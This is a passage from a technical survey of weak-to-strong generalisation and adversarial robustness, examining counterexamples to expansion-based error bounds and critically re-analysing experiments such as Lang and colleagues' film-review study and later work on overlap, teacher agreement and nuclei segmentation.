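The consistency result of Wei and colleagues excludes the constant classifier by requiring that a classifier use every label often enough. Lang and colleagues exclude it through the teacher's labels. Their theorems treat the positive reviews separately, and a student that labels them all negative disagrees with every correct teacher label among them. Its disagreement d is then so high that the theorems give no guarantee. This exclusion works only if the teacher labels some positive reviews correctly. If the teacher covers only negative reviews,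 a student can match it perfectly by always answering "negative".

A constant classifier can score best even when the measure checks correctness as well as agreement. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, use a common measure called robust loss, which counts an input as a failure if the classifier gives any point within radius r a label other than the input's true label. They put half of the probability on each of two points less than r apart, one negative and one positive. The perfect classifier fails at both points, since each lies within r of a point with the other label. The constant classifier fails at only one of them, and no classifier does better. In the [0, 1] example, the perfect classifier fails on a share 2r of inputs and the constant one fails on half, so the constant one has the lower robust loss once r exceeds 0.25.

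### An isolated cluster

Correct labels in one part of the data may not help in another. Suppose that 20% of T, the uncovered negative reviews, form a cluster C whose members have neighbours only in C. A student labels every review in C positive and every other review correctly. Its disagreement rate is 0 throughout C, so it is η-robust there for every η. It also never disagrees with a correct teacher label, yet it is wrong on 20% of T.

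The example breaks the condition that robust mistake sets in T expand to S_good, the covered reviews that the teacher labels correctly. C is a robust mistake set with P(C | T) = 0.2, and it has no neighbours in S_good, so

P(N(C) | S_good) = 0.

Expansion therefore fails for every c > 0, unless q is at least 0.2 and C is small enough to be exempt. In that case the error bound is also at least 0.2, which allows for this mistake. The condition of Wei and colleagues also fails, because the neighbourhood of C is no larger than C.

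No test of agreement could reveal the problem, because renaming labels can leave every disagreement rate unchanged. This happens when the labels are swapped inside a cluster that no edge joins to the rest of the data. With two labels and m such clusters, at least 2^m classifiers share the same disagreement rate at every input, so identifying the correct one requires a correct label from each cluster.

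Even then, the guarantee depends on how well the cluster connects to the correct labels. Suppose the teacher correctly labels some reviews next to C that make up 1% of S_good, and the student mislabels these too. C makes up 20% of T but reaches only 1% of S_good, so c is at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. If the teacher mislabels 10% of the covered negative reviews and the student corrects them all, the total disagreement d is 0.109. The basic bound is then 0.109/(0.05 × 0.9), or 242%, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

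An isolated cluster of covered reviews causes a similar problem if the teacher mislabels all of it. A student that copies the teacher there is consistent but wrong, and no correctly labelled review has a neighbour in the cluster. If the cluster contains all of the teacher's mistakes, correct labels cannot spread to any of them, so expansion from S_good to S_bad fails for every c > 0.

Limiting which classifiers the student can learn can also exclude these examples, since the theorems require expansion only for mistakes that the student might make. For example, a linear classifier cannot single out C if its representation mixes C with other negative reviews.

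Merkli, Bielik and colleagues report in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* that robustly trained models are often robust on many of the inputs they misclassify, which gives a false sense of safety. Their training method uses true labels to reward robustness on inputs the model gets right and discourage it on the others. The model can then decline to answer wherever it is not robust.

### Competing definitions of adversarial risk

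A classifier's adversarial risk is the share of inputs near which an attacker can find an adversarial example. The risk depends on whether one compares the classifier's label for the altered input with its label for the original input (prediction change), the original input's true label (corrupted instance) or the altered input's true label (error region). The table gives the risks, as percentages, in the [0, 1] example for an attacker who can move an input by up to 0.1.

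| Classifier | Ordinary error | Average disagreement γ | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, boundary at 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Boundary at 0.3 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Always "negative" | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Opposite of the perfect classifier | 100 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The perfect classifier has no error-region risk because it is never wrong. Under the other definitions, 20% of inputs contribute to its risk because the true label changes within the attacker's reach. The perfect classifier, its opposite and the one with the misplaced boundary all have the same average disagreement and the same prediction-change risk.

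Diochnos and colleagues found a large difference between the definitions in a standard learning problem. Each input is 100 random bits, and its true label is positive if all the bits in a fixed subset are 1. The learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be 1 and drops a bit from the rule whenever a positive training example has a 0 there. If the true subset has 20 bits, only about one input in a million is positive, so a sample of 7,232 examples almost never contains one. Without a positive example, the learned rule still requires all 100 bits and is wrong on fewer than one input in a million.

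On average, an attacker must flip about 50 bits to change this rule's prediction, but only about 10 to make it wrong. Around half of the 20 relevant bits are already 1, and setting the rest to 1 makes the true label positive while the rule still predicts negative. The rule looks very robust when measured by prediction change because its prediction stays the same when the true label changes. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition, although applying it requires the true labels of altered inputs.

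*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* suggests that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy observed in adversarial training may come from a definition of robust error that requires the same output throughout a neighbourhood. The paper proposes "local equivariance" instead, which allows the output to change with the input.

### Concentric spheres

A classifier can be almost perfect and still have mistakes close to most inputs, even if the true label never changes nearby. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues showed this on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and its label is the sphere it lies on. A classifier that checks whether the distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 is always right.

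"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) trained a network with two hidden layers to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Searches along the inner sphere from random starting points still found mistakes, and the nearest one found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

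Their theorem applies to any classifier that mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof looks for the arrangement of mistakes that keeps them as far as possible from other points, which is a cap cut off by a flat plane. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to its equator, because each coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. In 500 dimensions, a cap that holds 1% of the sphere starts only 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10 above the equator. A cap that holds one ten-millionth starts at about 0.23. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 thus only slightly more than doubles the distance.

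Such a cap has almost no effect on the neighbour disagreement rate. From a point on the equator, a random move of length 0.2 typically changes the height by only 0.2/√500 ≈ 0.009. The point would have to rise more than eleven times as far to reach the 1% cap, so the disagreement rate is practically zero. The classifier is therefore η-robust at that point for any measurable η, yet an attacker can cause a mistake by moving the point about 0.10. The theorem limits adversarial robustness but barely limits η-robustness for positive η. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the similar jump in Robey and colleagues' example of two Gaussian clouds a phase transition.

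Diochnos and colleagues prove a similar limit for inputs made of random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of 10,000-bit inputs, an attacker can raise its error to 50% by flipping about 117 bits per input, and to 99% by flipping about 234.

A simpler network shows how such rare mistakes arise. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. It makes no mistakes if and only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. On a typical point the wrong values average out, and they cause mistakes only on points that lie unusually far along a few axes. With 50 million points, the same network learned a perfect boundary.

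The theorem does not carry over directly to images. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of hypothetical mistakes that covered 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3, so the geometry of the data allows more robust classifiers.

Even on the spheres, the difficulty depends on the method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a feature that gives a near-perfect classifier under attack. Copying the label of the nearest training point fails, because a random point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from another random point on that sphere but only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner sphere.

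### Separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that robustness and accuracy need not conflict if the classes are far enough apart. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs with different true labels are at least 2r apart. Their classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input x by less than r, it stays less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier is right at x and throughout the ball of radius r around it.

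They measured the separation in four image datasets. Distance here is the largest change to any single pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance between classes in the training set | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Smallest distance from a test image to another class in the training set | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |
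| Usual attack radius | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack radius, although Yang and colleagues first had to remove a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from the last two datasets. They acknowledge that these samples do not prove the underlying distributions are separated.

The theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but constructing it requires knowing the full extent of every class, which a training sample does not show. *CÆNL* (2026) gives an example with two classes that are far apart, one with points at (1/4, 2/5) and (1/4, 3/5) and the other with points at (3/4, 2/5) and (3/4, 3/5). It constructs networks that match one another's outputs on all four points and classify them perfectly, but some of these networks change every prediction after an arbitrarily small perturbation. Accuracy on the original points therefore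 cannot show which network is robust.

In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods also had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the amount of training data. Bunzel finds that the latest robust models are closer in accuracy to ordinary models than early ones were, but that the difference is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

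Classes often overlap, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares two ideal classifiers for two overlapping classes. The Bayes classifier gives each input its more probable label, and the robust classifier minimises the error under attacks of size ε. If the set of available classifiers is unrestricted and one label becomes clearly more probable on each side of the Bayes boundary, the two classifiers' regions differ by a distance of at most order √ε. This bound improves to order ε for smooth boundaries. An earlier bound of order ε^(1/(d+2)) was nearly useless in high dimensions. Ignoring constants, it gives 0.99 at ε = 0.01 and d = 784, compared with 0.1 for √ε.

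The two-point example does not contradict this result, because its attack radius exceeds the distance between the classes, whereas Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let ε shrink. They also prove a version for finite samples, but it may need as many as ε^(−3d) examples, which is 10³⁰ for ε = 0.1 in ten dimensions.

Separation removes only the counterexamples in which a correct classifier is not robust. It can make consistent mistakes harder to detect, because neighbourhoods that never cross between classes may also fail to connect inputs within a class. If two photographs of cats are further apart than the neighbourhood radius and no other inputs link them, they fall in separate clusters, and a classifier can give every input in either cluster the same wrong label without any neighbours disagreeing.

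### Neighbourhoods that adapt to the data

A single radius may be too large where classes are close together and needlessly small where they are far apart. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, therefore argue for a radius that varies with the data. Their earlier paper defines the margin rate as the share of inputs within r of the best classifier's boundary. If this share is at most ε, minimising robust loss at radius r raises ordinary error by at most ε. When each input has a single true label, the resulting classifier also differs from the best one on at most a share ε of inputs. In the [0, 1] example with r = 0.1, ε is 0.2. For some distributions, however, a slightly larger radius makes the two classifiers differ on half of the inputs.

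Chowdhury and Urner adapt the radius by surrounding each training input with a ball that reaches at most halfway to the nearest training input with a different label, so balls with different labels cannot overlap. They then add random points from each ball to the training data, with the same label as its centre. If the labels are deterministic, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest point in this enlarged training set still approaches zero error as the sample grows, though their guarantee requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

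Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, define the neighbourhood V_x as the points closer to x than to any input for which the other label is at least as probable. In the [0, 1] example, the neighbourhood of 0.3 contains everything below 0.4, and the neighbourhood of 0.49 contains everything below 0.495. They extend the Bayes classifier to points outside the data by giving each point the label of the nearest class. This classifier keeps the best possible accuracy even if an attacker can move each x anywhere within V_x. No classifier with the same accuracy can be robust on a strictly larger region around every input.

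A vote among the k nearest training inputs approaches this ideal if k grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size while its share of the sample shrinks to zero. Slower growth can be enough for accuracy alone, but it can fail here because the vote has to be right throughout V_x, not just at typical inputs.

The theorems of Lang and colleagues require symmetric neighbourhoods, and these are not symmetric. For example, the neighbourhood of 0.3 contains 0.05, but the neighbourhood of 0.05 stops at 0.275. Adding the missing reverse links would make them symmetric without joining inputs that have different true labels.

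A harder problem is that both methods use labels to set the neighbourhoods, so unlabelled data alone is no longer enough to measure the disagreement rate. If the labels come from an imperfect teacher, the neighbourhoods can also reinforce its mistakes. The two-word rule labels the "incredible burden" review positive, so Chowdhury and Urner's method would surround that review with more training points labelled positive.

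## Experiments that measure the conditions of the expansion theorems

The counterexamples show that low disagreement alone is not enough to bound a student's error. Inputs the student gets wrong must also have neighbours that the teacher labels correctly, and inputs it gets right must have neighbours that the teacher labels wrongly. Lang and colleagues tested whether this holds in practice on their film reviews, and a few later studies have looked at other data. Most of this work measures expansion or something related to it, and very little measures how often the student gives neighbouring inputs different labels.

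### The film-review experiment

The 81.8% accuracy of the SentenceBERT student trained on the two-word rule's labels is an average over five runs. IMDb supplies 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. Each run trained on a random 80% of the training reviews that the rule covers and used the other 20% to decide when to stop. That decision relied only on the rule's labels, whereas many earlier studies used true labels for it, which raises accuracy considerably.

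With true labels for the test reviews, it is easy to estimate the teacher's error α and the student's disagreement with the teacher, d. Expansion is harder to measure because it requires neighbours, which Lang and colleagues had to generate. Their procedure n takes a review x in region A and produces one neighbour n(x) in region B. If n(x) lands in a set U, then x is a neighbour of U, so

P(N(U) | A) ≥ P(n(x) ∈ U | A).

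Dividing the right side by P(U | B) gives an estimate of c for the set U. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can be too low but not too high, because the procedure may not produce all of x's neighbours in U.

The paraphrases came from the following steps:

1. A paraphrase model rewrites a covered review with the words "horrible" and "incredible" blocked, which gives an uncovered neighbour.
2. If the rule mislabelled the original, GPT-4 rewrites a random sentence of the uncovered version to include the correct word. "An incredible burden" becomes "a burden" and then "a horrible burden".
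3. After each rewrite, a classifier trained on true labels checks that the review still has the same true label. If it does not, the procedure tries again.

The last version is two rewrites away from the original, so the test of correction uses wider neighbourhoods than the test of coverage.

For correction, the set U contains the reviews in S_good that the student labels correctly. Lang and colleagues computed c for each of the five students and kept the smallest value. They put this value and the largest d from the five runs into Theorem B.1, the tighter correction bound.

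| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion c from S_good to S_bad | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher's error α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement with the teacher d | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Computed bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error, reported as the worst of five runs | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The bound for negative reviews is easy to recompute. First, c′ = 0.848/(0.89 + 0.848 × 0.11) ≈ 0.862. If the student is robust everywhere, then

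e ≤ (0.12 − 0.11 × 0.725) / (1 − 2 × 0.862 × 0.11) ≈ 0.040/0.810 ≈ 0.050.

This is less than half of the teacher's error, and the student corrected many of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews. For positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, and there was no clear correction. The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from only two classes, one teacher and one kind of student. A bound above α also does not predict whether the student will improve on the teacher, because the student can do better than the bound requires. Lang and colleagues report no measured expansion for the words-only student, which would have been an informative comparison.

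The reported worst error of 0.04 is also hard to reconcile with the accuracies in the same paper. On covered negative reviews, the student's accuracy over five runs averaged 95.5% (an error of 4.5%), with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. At least one run must therefore have had an error of about 5.1% or more, so the worst run's error may have slightly exceeded the computed bound. This would not contradict the theorem, because the computed bound leaves out a term.

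### The missing robustness term

The missing term is the one for ρ_S, the share of covered inputs on which the student is not η-robust. Lang and colleagues ignored it because they wanted to test for expansion. Putting it back changes the bound for negative reviews to

e ≤ 0.050 + 0.234 ρ_S,

which is below the teacher's error of 0.11 only if ρ_S is below about 0.26. So the guarantee of correction survives if at most about 26% of the covered negative reviews are non-robust. With the teacher's error at 10.5%, as in the more precise accuracy figures, the limit is about 23%.

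Whether this is a generous allowance depends on η. The theorem assumes robust expansion, but Lang and colleagues measured ordinary expansion, which is the same only at η = 0. For a positive η, the target region must receive more than a fraction η of the edge weight. The rule covers about 8% of negative reviews, with about 7% in S_good and 0.9% in S_bad. If paraphrases of negative reviews fall into these regions in proportion to their size, η must be below about 0.07 for expansion into S_good and below about 0.009 for expansion into S_bad. Correction depends on S_bad, so the stricter limit applies.

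Robust expansion shrinks to nothing as η approaches 0.009, so η must be well below that limit. If deleting a fraction η of the edge weight removes neighbours in S_bad proportionally, c falls from 0.848 to 0.848(1 − η/0.009). For a perfectly robust student, the bound improves on the teacher only if c is above about 0.585, which requires η below about 0.003. If the Markov lemma is the only evidence about ρ_S, then even with the best choice of η, the bound improves on the teacher only if the student gives different labels to no more than about one in 5,000 random neighbour pairs. The requirement would be looser if paraphrases of "horrible" reviews used "incredible" more often than other negative reviews do, but there is no obvious reason to expect this.

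Measuring ρ_S directly would avoid the lemma but require far more paraphrases. To support r(f, x) ≤ 0.009 for one review with 95% confidence, about 330 random paraphrases would all have to get the same label as the original. The procedure for measuring expansion needs only one suitable neighbour per review. It selects that neighbour by region, so its output cannot serve as a random sample of neighbours.

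The words-only student shows how badly the calculation can fail without the robustness term. This student copies the rule, so d = 0 and the covered negative reviews it labels correctly are exactly those in S_good. The paraphrase procedure gives every mislabelled review a neighbour in S_good, so the measured c would be 1. The computed bound would then be

(0 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.22) ≈ −0.14,

which is impossible for an error rate. The student's actual error is the same as the teacher's. Theorem B.1 itself is not at fault, because an exact copy of the teacher fails its expansion condition once only robust reviews count. Ordinary expansion, measured without regard to robustness, can therefore be perfect for a student that corrects nothing.

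### How far the measured expansion can be trusted

The theorems require expansion for every classifier that the training method might produce, but five retrainings test only five of them. An exhaustive search is impractical because, as Lang and colleagues note, checking the expansion of all subsets exactly is coNP-complete. The true minimum of c may therefore be lower than the smallest of the five values. This would affect claims about any further student, but not the bounds for those five, because the proof for each student uses only that student's set of correct answers.

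Lang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far expansion measured on a sample can exceed its true value for any classifier in a class. The bound grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce, and shrinks as the sample grows. It is too loose to be useful in this experiment. SentenceBERT represents each review with 768 numbers, so the linear classifiers have a VC dimension of 769, and the test set contains only about 110 negative reviews that the rule mislabels. With these values the bound is around 100, whereas c itself is below 1. For a single classifier fixed in advance, sampling error is much smaller, roughly 0.04 on the share of paraphrases that land in U.

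The paraphrase filter is another source of bias. It needs a classifier trained on true labels, which would not be available in a real application of weak supervision. If that classifier was the linear one on SentenceBERT, which is wrong on 10.6% of test reviews, it also uses the same representation of the text as the student. It would tend to keep paraphrases that are easy for the student and reject those on which the two classifiers make the same mistake. This would make the measured expansion too high for correct answers and too low for mistakes.

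### Bounds for uncovered reviews

For reviews that the rule does not cover, the tighter bound uses the expansion of the student's mistakes to S_good (c₁) and of its correct answers to S_bad (c₂).

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| c₂ | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Computed bound | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Both bounds hold and are better than guessing. They depend heavily on c₂, which accounts for the student correcting the teacher's mistakes. Without c₂, the bound would be d/(c₁(1 − α)), which is 84% for negative reviews and 58% for positive ones.

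The result for negative reviews is weaker than it looks. Theorem B.2 applies only if the ratio of the smaller expansion constant to the larger one exceeds 2α. Here the ratio is 0.16/0.98 ≈ 0.16 and 2α is 0.22, so the theorem as stated does not cover these reviews. The inequality behind it still gives a bound close to the reported 0.37 if the student is robust on all of T, the uncovered negative reviews, but each percentage point of non-robust reviews adds about four points to the bound. The theorem also requires d + ρ_T < c₁(1 − q − α), which fails once more than about 2% of these reviews are non-robust. For positive reviews, that condition holds until about 21% are non-robust, although the bound from the same inequality exceeds 50% when ρ_T reaches roughly 10%.

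Lang and colleagues also checked the older approach of Wei and colleagues, adapted to η-robust students. Its theorem requires the student's mistakes on S_bad to expand to S_good with c above α/(1 − α). The measured c was 0.17 for negative reviews, above the threshold of 0.12, but 0.32 for positive reviews, below the threshold of 0.49. The older theorem therefore does not apply to positive reviews, at least with paraphrases as neighbours. Theorem B.1 does apply to them, but its bound of 0.37 does not guarantee an improvement.

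### Changing how much easy and hard inputs overlap

An experimenter can also change the data in a way that should strengthen expansion and see whether the student improves. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* by sorting inputs by the patterns they contain. A weak model can use easy patterns but not hard ones, and inputs that contain both are called overlap inputs. The weak teacher labels overlap inputs well because of the easy pattern. A strong student can learn the hard pattern from them and apply it to inputs that contain only the hard pattern.

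Their theorem adapts the correction result of Lang and colleagues. Let ε be the teacher's error on hard-only inputs and d_H the student's disagreement with the teacher there. Let d_O and ρ_O be the student's disagreement and non-robust share on correctly labelled overlap inputs. The student's error on hard-only inputs is then at most

d_H + ε − 2cε(1 − d_O − ρ_O),

where c measures expansion between the overlap inputs and the hard-only inputs that the teacher mislabels. Take ε = 0.4, d_H = 0.4, d_O = 0.05 and c = 0.8. If 5% of the overlap inputs are non-robust, the bound is about 0.22, which is much better than the teacher. If 40% are, it is about 0.45 and no longer guarantees any improvement. The simplified version in the main text combines η-robustness with ordinary expansion, which is sufficient only at η = 0.

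Real inputs are not marked as easy or hard, so Shin and colleagues had to guess. They classed an input as hard-only if the weak model had low confidence on it. Among the others, they counted an input as overlap if its representation had a large inner product with that of some hard-only input. They then built training sets with overlap shares from 0% to 100%. On 19 language datasets, the teacher was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a linear classifier trained on the internal representation of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. On nine further datasets, the teacher combined several hand-written rules and the student was a small neural network.

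Students generally improved as the overlap share rose. Some did worse than their teacher when overlap was low, and some came close to a student trained on true labels when it was high. In a simulation with known patterns, most of the gain was on hard-only inputs, as the theory predicts.

The simulation gives clearer evidence than the real datasets, where the non-overlap inputs include those on which the teacher has low confidence. Replacing them with overlap inputs therefore probably also makes the teacher's labels more accurate, which would help the student even if no answers spread between neighbours. The main experiments vary the estimated overlap but do not measure c or the student's disagreement rate, so they test a proposed cause of expansion rather than the expansion condition itself.

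More accurate labels do not always produce a better student, however. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, asked a weak model to answer each mathematics question ten times and kept only the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. Stricter filtering made the remaining labels more accurate, but the student improved only up to a point and then got worse. The filtering had also made the questions easier and less varied. Their average difficulty had fallen from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale of one to five, and the share on counting and probability had dropped from 10.79% to 4.31%.

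Shi and colleagues relate this to the theory of Lang and colleagues, arguing that filtering helps with correction but harms coverage because the student no longer sees hard questions. They then had the improved student answer the discarded questions and used its consistent answers as training labels. For Llama 3 on grade-school problems, accuracy was 75.20% without filtering, 80.28% with it and 81.50% after adding those questions back. The result is consistent with expansion, since hard questions should be harder to reach when no training questions are near them. But we would expect the same result from any learner whose training questions are easier than its test questions.

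### Agreement among teachers

*DC-W2S*, the work on judging steps of biological reasoning, tests whether agreement in a neighbourhood identifies useful labels. Its two scores measure how much the automatic judges agree on a step and on the steps nearest to it. Neither score uses the student's predictions, so neither estimates r(f, x). The judges could agree throughout a neighbourhood while the student's label changes from step to step, or they could disagree while the student's label stays the same.

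The researchers divided about 4.2 million steps into four groups according to whether each score was high or low, and trained students on different combinations of these groups. Each student chose the best of eight answers to questions about what happens when a gene is switched off. One test used a cell type absent from the student's training data, and another used a different task, linking genetic variants to disease. For the second task, the table shows results for two ways of deciding which genes are similar enough for their steps to count as neighbours. All figures are F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives found.

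| Judges' agreement in the training labels | New cell type | Disease task, neighbours from cell images | Disease task, neighbours from proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on the step and on its neighbours | 63.4 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
| High on the step only | 60.6 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| High on the neighbours only | 57.5 | 86.3 | 89.5 |
| Low on both | 52.4 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| High on both, plus high on the step only | 64.2 | 90.2 | 84.7 |
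| High on both, plus high on the neighbours only | 64.7 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| High on both, plus low on both | 64.2 | 90.1 | 90.2 |

For the new cell type, the groups rank in the expected order when used alone, but the first group contains about 62% of the step labels, so it has more labels as well as more reliable ones. Adding any other group to it changes the test score by only about one point, and labels with low agreement on both scores help about as much as labels with high agreement on the step. On the disease task, low-agreement labels do at least as well as high-agreement ones when protein data define the neighbours, and adding them to the first group gives the best score in that column. The test has only a few hundred questions, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The results do not show that neighbourhood agreement reliably identifies the more useful labels.

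The choice of neighbours also matters. When text similarity alone defined the neighbourhoods, steps with low agreement on both scores could be more useful than steps with high agreement only among the neighbours. The researchers suggest that steps with similar wording can concern unrelated biology. If so, those neighbourhoods violate the assumption that neighbours share a true label.

The student also outperformed one of its teachers, a large language model acting as judge, with an average F1 score of 68.5% against 50.7%. This gap overstates the correction effect, because the judge's prompt included the correct final answer when it labelled the training steps, but presumably not when it chose between answers in the test.

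### Training a student to agree with itself

A more direct experiment would change the student's own disagreement rate and observe the effect on its errors. *COSMOS* (Rachmut, Ge and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with a system in which many clients train separate models without sharing their private data. The clients label a common pool of public images. A server groups clients with similar labels, trains one model per group on their averaged predictions, and sends that model's labels back. The clients and the server both train with a penalty for predicting differently on an image and on sampled neighbours, such as shifted or rotated copies.

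For their guarantee, they assume, like Wei and colleagues, worst-case robustness of the true labels and expansion with c > 3. In each round, the error of the server's model is at most 2w/(c − 1) times the client's error, plus a term that shrinks as the public pool grows. Here w ≥ 1 measures the mismatch between public and private images. With w = 1 and c = 5, the factor is one half.

The system was more accurate than three alternatives on four image datasets. Rachmut and colleagues do not report the expansion of these datasets or the disagreement rate of the trained models. They also give no result for training without the penalty, so the improvement could come from the server's larger model or from the grouping of clients. Their theory sets the weight of the penalty to 2c/(c + 1), which is always below 2, but a weight of 5 worked best in practice. The two weights are not strictly comparable,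 because the theory uses a count of label changes and the training uses a smoother loss, but the success of the larger weight does not confirm the theory either.

### A reported non-robust share

Among these later studies, only the work on cell nuclei by Bai, Li and colleagues (December 2025) gives a value for the student's robustness. The student learned to outline nuclei in images of rat brain. Its teacher was the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose program for outlining objects, combined with simple rules to remove duplicate outlines. The student trained on 2,494 image tiles that the teacher had outlined and on artificial examples of overlapping nuclei. To measure errors, the researchers outlined the nuclei in 100 of the training tiles by hand. They counted an outline of an isolated nucleus as correct if the area inside both it and the true outline was more than 70% of the area inside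 either.

The teacher was wrong on 19% of nuclei and the student on 16% according to the table of results, or 17% according to the text. The two disagreed on 17%. With a measured expansion of 0.43 and a non-robust share of 0.15, the reported bound is 0.32. The formula in the paper has lost its plus signs, but the value roughly matches the simpler correction bound of Lang and colleagues:

(0.38/0.62) × 0.15 + 0.17 + 0.19 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.43) ≈ 0.33.

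The bound is only weak support for the theory, although the researchers describe it as reasonably close to the observed error and count this in the theory's favour. It is well above the teacher's error, so it does not predict any correction. It is also only slightly below d + α = 0.36, a bound that holds for every student without any assumption about neighbours. Theorem B.1 gives a tighter bound of about 0.25, which is still above the teacher's error of 0.19. Even a perfectly robust student would get a bound of about 0.22 with these values of c and d.

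The non-robust share of 0.15 is also hard to interpret. The paper defines it at η = 0 as the share of nuclei with at least one neighbour "in feature space" that gets a different label. It does not explain which features or distance define a neighbour, or how many neighbours the researchers checked. At η = 0 a single disagreement makes a nucleus non-robust, so checking only some neighbours would make the figure too low. What counts as a different label is also unclear, because every nucleus has its own outline and the paper gives no rule for when two outlines are the same.

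The student scored 77.3% and the teacher 76.0% on a standard measure of how well predicted outlines match true ones, tested on 100 hand-outlined tiles from the other half of the brain slice. But the student used eight image channels and the teacher only two, so part of the gain may come from the extra information. A simpler student that used the same two channels as the teacher scored 76.3%.

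## Tests of robust regions against human labels and new inputs

The expansion theorems count only neighbours that share a true label, so Lang and colleagues had a trained classifier check every paraphrase. Researchers who work with images usually skip this check and assume that a change smaller than some radius never alters the true label. Under that assumption, a classifier that labels an image correctly and keeps that label throughout the neighbourhood is right everywhere in it. Several groups have tested this assumption by asking people to label the altered images. Others have examined whether the regions where a classifier provably keeps its label contain any new inputs.

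### Changing the digit but not the prediction

An invariance-based adversarial example is an input altered so that its true label changes but the classifier's label does not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Nearly every pixel of an MNIST digit is close to black or white, so a network can first round each pixel to 0 or 1 and lose hardly any accuracy. Rounding removes most small changes, which makes the network very robust. But if someone uses a grey just below one half to add the strokes that turn a 1 into a 4, a person sees a 4 while the network still receives the rounded image of the 1.

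To find such images for ordinary classifiers, they started from 100 random test digits. For each one, they slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, and picked the version closest to the test digit. They then altered the test digit in two ways. The first copied from the chosen image only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary to change the digit, about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The second moved every pixel towards the chosen image by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) also used a limit of 0.4 and added a set of images that one of them edited by hand.

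Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A digit's label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Made automatically: digit changed (%) | Edited by hand: digit changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels, by any amount | 55 | – |
| All pixels, by up to 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| All pixels, by up to 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

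The 55% figure is probably too high under the 70% rule. The text of the 2019 paper lists 48 changed digits, 34 unchanged and 18 without agreement, which add up to 100. For the limit of 0.3, it lists 14 changed digits instead of 21. The higher figures may count every image whose most common answer changed, the rule the researchers used to choose images for testing classifiers.

The next table shows how often four classifiers agreed with people on images whose digit had changed.

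| Classifier | About 26 pixels (%) | Up to 0.3 (%) | Up to 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80 | 33 | 51 |
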